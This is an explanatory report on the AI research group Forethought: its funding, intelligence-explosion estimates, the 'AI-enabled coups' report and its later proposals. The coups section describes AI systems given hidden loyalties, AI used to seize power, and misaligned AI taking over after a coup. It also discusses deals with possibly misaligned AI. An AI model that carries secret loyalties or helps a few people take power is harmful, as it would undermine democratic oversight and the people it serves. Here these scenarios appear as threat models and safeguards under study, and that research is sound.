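Forethought was legally separate from Effective Ventures by the time it launched. The trustees of Effective Ventures UK reported that Forethought completed its spin-out on 28 February 2025, eleven days before the announcement. Forethought is now a non-profit company based in Oxford.

Before leaving, the staff prepared the launch paper and others on how an intelligence explosion would unfold, on precedents for governing AGI projects internationally, and on AI tools that could help people cope with rapid change. They also recruited three people. The Foundation's old fund at EV UK received £256,786 and spent £380,550 in the year to June 2025, so it probably paid for at least part of the work behind the launch. The fund still held £153,495 at the end of that year, and EV UK's trustees did not explain why.

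The founders said that two wealthy donors had given them enough to continue at their current size until about March 2026. They wanted another $1 million to $2 million to hire more researchers, get funding from more donors and have two years of funding in hand.

The founders did not name Forethought's two main donors, and one commenter on the EA Forum objected that AI is full of conflicts of interest and that the founders were supposed to value transparency. The founders answered other questions in the same discussion but apparently not this one. Their silence may not mean much, since they also seem to have left a question about American politics unanswered. The objection is still a good one, because Forethought hoped to influence AI companies and governments, and readers might reasonably want to know whether its main donors had money in AI. Donors can have innocent reasons for staying anonymous,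 but outsiders had no way to check whether these donors did.

MacAskill wrote that Good Ventures, a large funder, had narrowed the range of causes it supported and was unlikely to fund the new group for the time being. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who later gave Forethought a grant, wrote in a comment on Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems* that Open Philanthropy could not fund Forethought directly but still endorsed it. He did not give the reasons for this restriction and said he didn't think they were particularly important.

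## What Forethought has done since its launch, March 2025 to December 2026

Forethought published more than 20 papers in its first year. One of the earliest examined whether, once AI does AI research, better software will keep producing even better software at an accelerating pace. The launch paper had given this roughly even odds.

### Whether AI research would speed itself up

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagined that AI had taken over all AI research and that the supply of chips then stopped growing. Better software would let the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, which would improve the software again. But good ideas would get harder to find. They called the result a software intelligence explosion if progress kept accelerating, and a fizzle if it slowed down.

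The outcome depends on a number they call r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when a gain in ability is worth as much. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it. So:

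time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one

Each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last if r is 2, and twice as long if r is 0.5. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r stayed at 2, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about 3.4 months. No real system could do that, because r must fall to zero as software approaches physical limits. If r stayed at 0.5, the fourth doubling would finish after 15 months.

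Most of the evidence on r came from Epoch AI, a research group that compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast the number of researchers grows. For image recognition it put r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Eth and Davidson raised these estimates because the figures leave out some of the ways AI gets more capable, then lowered them because the number of chips would no longer be growing. They estimated r at about 0.5 to 2, and put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%.

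The main objection is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments. Eth and Davidson replied that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI had forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Training a new model also takes months, but Eth and Davidson replied that each training run could be shorter than the last. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months.

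Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI were not persuaded. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they estimated from AI companies' spending that a 1% increase in computing power raises effective research effort by about 0.67%. If computing power stays fixed, a 1% increase in AI researchers raises it by only about 0.33%, so they divided their estimates of r by three, which put all of them below 1. They also argued that counting published papers is a poor way to measure research effort, and proposed giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much the budgets matter.

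In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden made a more detailed estimate. They started with the image recognition figure and adjusted it step by step.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Training efficiency also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Gains made after the main training run | 4 |
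| Less growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's range for r was 0.4 to 3.6. Their two hardware steps together cut r by more than half, close to Ho and Whitfill's cut of two thirds. Using the larger cut in the same table gives a final r of about 0.9 instead of 1.2, just low enough to imply slowing progress instead of an explosion. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the two upward steps, which nearly triple the starting figure. Davidson and Houlden based the first of these on toy experiments and studies of human productivity, so it is not very reliable.

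In November 2026, METR, a group that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, published an assessment of how much AI research had sped up at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that progress there had roughly doubled in speed and that METR thought AI was the main cause. He now expected AI to take over AI research sooner than he had before, and thought an intelligence explosion was somewhat more likely.

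Davidson was more cautious about the second conclusion, which he thought "could still go either way". More capable AI had added much more research labour than he expected, and research effort seemed to produce a bit more progress. But he had learned little about whether extra labour can make up for scarce chips. Growth in training compute had not sped up along with progress, which counts against the most extreme version of the objection but doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace. The evidence also comes from a single company, which withheld some details. That company's computing power was still growing, while the model covers the case where computing power isn't growing.

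His colleague James Tillman raised further doubts in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from the same day. He argued that some breakthroughs, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only show their advantage at large scale, so AI researchers limited to small experiments might miss them. He also questioned one of the estimates of how far software could improve before reaching its limits.

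### How a few people could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) expanded the launch paper's warning about loyal automated armies into a full report, *AI-enabled coups*, which became Forethought's most widely noticed paper. They thought that the most likely plotters were leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

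Loyal AI could replace civil servants as well as soldiers. A plotter could also build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that other people, including the armed forces, used. Or a few senior officials could keep the best AI to themselves and use its skill in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking to gain power until they could take over.

To guard against these dangers, Davidson and colleagues proposed that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced AI with several parties. They also proposed that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

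Announcing *AI-enabled coups* on the Alignment Forum, Davidson and colleagues rated the risk of such coups as comparable in importance to AI takeover, and much more neglected. A reader on the forum LessWrong added that a human coup could open the way for misaligned AI to take over, because a plotter who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use people to keep it under control. If so, safeguards against coups are worth having even for someone who worries mainly about misalignment.

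Sharing powerful AI more widely gives more people the chance to build a bioweapon or a misaligned superintelligence, as MacAskill acknowledged when he spoke to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in February 2026. He still favoured spreading power, because the people who rise to absolute power are often far worse than average and have nobody to correct them. He preferred a group of democracies building superintelligence together to any one country doing it, because the democracies are unlikely to all become authoritarian. This is a good argument against a single ruler, but it is less helpful for deciding how many companies or countries should have AI that could design a plague.

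### Better Futures

In its first year, Forethought published the *Better Futures* essays, which discuss the founders' claim that reaching a near-best future might matter even more than surviving.

Some invented numbers show how this could be true. Suppose humanity has a 75% chance of surviving, and the future survivors would get is worth 20% of the best possible one. The expected value is then 15% of the best. Making survival certain raises it to 20%, while making the survivors' future ideal raises it to 75%. The second gain is larger whenever the chance of survival is higher than the fraction of the best future's value that survivors would get. Someone who thinks AI will very probably kill everyone should therefore put survival first. With a 10% chance of surviving, certain survival would raise the expected value from 2% to 20%, and an ideal future would raise it only to 10%.

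But a large gap may be impossible to close. People know roughly what extinction is and how to make it less likely, but nobody knows what the best future looks like. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill agreed that utopias have a bad record and that philosophers' versions soon look dystopian. He proposed viatopia instead, a good starting point rather than a finished ideal. He compared it to the US Constitutional Convention, where delegates set a process for making decisions and left many decisions to later generations.

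This deals with our not knowing which future to aim for, but people still need to know which institutions would lead there. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) lists as open questions whether liberal democracy is enough and how much moral diversity matters. Until someone answers them, it is hard to say what a government or donor should do differently because of the essays.

MacAskill has also kept working on population ethics, the part of philosophy about how to compare futures with different people in them. Under his "saturation view", variety has value, so extra copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. This avoids the conclusion that the best future is one good life copied endlessly. Its main drawback is that extra suffering of a familiar kind also counts for less and less.

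### From arguments to proposals

In 2026, more of Forethought's work consisted of proposals that others could adopt. The EA Forum's *Forethought* page lists a set of concrete projects from March, a draft policy on honesty towards AI systems from May, and a June piece on model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their AI should behave.

Much of this concerned AI character, the dispositions companies give their models. MacAskill told Wiblin that if AI eventually does most of the world's work, its character will matter as much as the personality of an entire workforce, and that a handful of people now decide it. He wanted AI to do more than follow instructions, for example by helping users consider how their choices affect other people. Wiblin objected that many people would find it creepy for an AI to push them towards its own idea of virtue, especially if someone with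 very different values had designed it. MacAskill proposed limiting the AI to broad, uncontroversial aims rather than a particular moral view.

He also proposed making deals with AI that might be misaligned. An AI that values every dollar equally would want at least $500 trillion to give up a 50% chance of controlling a world worth $1 quadrillion. A strongly risk-averse AI would accept far less, so he suggested training AI to be risk-averse. However, an AI can't sue a company that breaks its promise, and it may suspect that the offer is another test. The honesty policy addresses the second problem, but only if companies follow it.

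### A larger organisation

In March 2025 Forethought's founders planned to stay small and were not actively hiring. By October they were advertising for research fellows and expected to hire at least three. They also sought $3.9 million, about two to four times what they had asked for at launch, to fund a larger budget until June 2027. Forethought had raised $5.2 million in the 12 months before its appeal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects.

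For 2026, Forethought budgeted $4.1 million for about 13 full-time posts, or $5.1 million for about 16 if it raised enough. The actual figures may differ. Either budget works out at about $318,000 per post, including programmes and overheads, which is more than the Foundation paid in stipends to all its 2022 fellows combined. Dalton, Davidson and MacAskill were on the leadership team.

Longview and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) were recommending Forethought to donors. In *Forethought has room for more funding*, the group's leader called Forethought "a high variance bet" and admitted that its value was hard to estimate.

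Forethought also hired for roles outside research. Stefan Torges, its head of strategic initiatives, looks for people who can put its ideas into practice, and has concentrated on preventing coups. Forethought's *Expression of interest* mentions possible future jobs in policy and community-building, and for engineers who would automate some of the group's research. The *Forethought* page of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, advertises weekly mentoring by Davidson, Moorhouse and their colleague Mia Taylor.

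Forethought's 2025 fundraising plans included fellowships, events and perhaps grants for outsiders. It was considering some of the same kinds of support the Foundation had offered, but for people working on AI.

### Who has taken up the work

Forethought reports that 80,000 Hours named its research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems, which placed extreme concentration of power second. It also reports that its staff advise people at leading AI companies, and that its work led Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, to start a venture capital fund for AI safety. The claim about 80,000 Hours is plausible, since that organisation interviewed both MacAskill and Davidson. But MacAskill also cofounded 80,000 Hours, so its interest is weak evidence of Forethought's reach outside effective altruism.

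Ethan Perez, who works on AI safety, wrote on Forethought's Manifund page that the group had been among the biggest influences on his research and had led him to new topics. Neel Nanda thought the coups report had been "somewhat influential" and that important people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind respected the group. He was one of its donors, though, and said he had not engaged much with its work.

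Forethought's published testimonials also come from supporters. Zach Freitas-Groff, the former fellow now at Longview, praised its influence on AI companies. Joe Carlsmith, another of those quoted, worked at Open Philanthropy, as Davidson had. They know the field well, but they were already sympathetic to this kind of research.

In 2026 Serhat, a commenter on the Manifund page, asked for stronger evidence. Serhat pointed out that Epoch's range for r runs from below 1 to well above it, so it can't show whether an explosion will happen, and that the coups report doesn't establish how likely each threat is. Eth and Davidson had acknowledged the first problem by giving such wide odds. Serhat also argued, fairly, that publications, podcast audiences and influence among like-minded researchers don't show that any danger has fallen. It would be much better evidence if a company audited its models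 for secret loyalties because of the coups report and published the results.

### Disputes over what to work on

The launch argument over gradual disempowerment was partly about how to choose problems to work on. The team member who expected people to stop the worst versions also thought that other bad outcomes would be hard to prevent. The commenter replied that Forethought was assuming someone else would deal with the problem, and that a neglected problem may need a lot of work before anyone can see how to solve it. MacAskill later put gradual disempowerment on a list of areas that deserved more people, but Forethought did not include it among its likely research topics for 2026.

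He published that list in October 2025, in a call for effective altruists to make the transition to a world with AGI a major part of their mission. He suggested that about 15% of them should work outside the movement's established causes at first, and 30% or more later. One reader replied that a movement can do a lot of good without new ideas, and that people who have spent years building skills in one area shouldn't abandon it too quickly. MacAskill answered that the next two decades would probably bring more change than the previous two centuries, so today's priorities were unlikely to stay right. Another reader thought the movement's real problem was that nobody could tell who was in charge or hold them to account, and that a new list of causes would not fix this.

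MacAskill conceded that work on the newer problems would help less if AGI arrived within about three years, but thought it would still do some good. If AGI did not arrive during the current surge of investment, he expected it might take much longer, and he planned to reconsider his focus after about five years.

Davidson's November 2026 update makes the first of these worries more pressing. Forethought had already listed being too slow to affect AGI as one of the most likely ways it could fail. AI companies could adopt its advice on model specifications or audits fairly quickly, but its work on space governance or a multinational AGI project depends on agreements between governments, which may take years.
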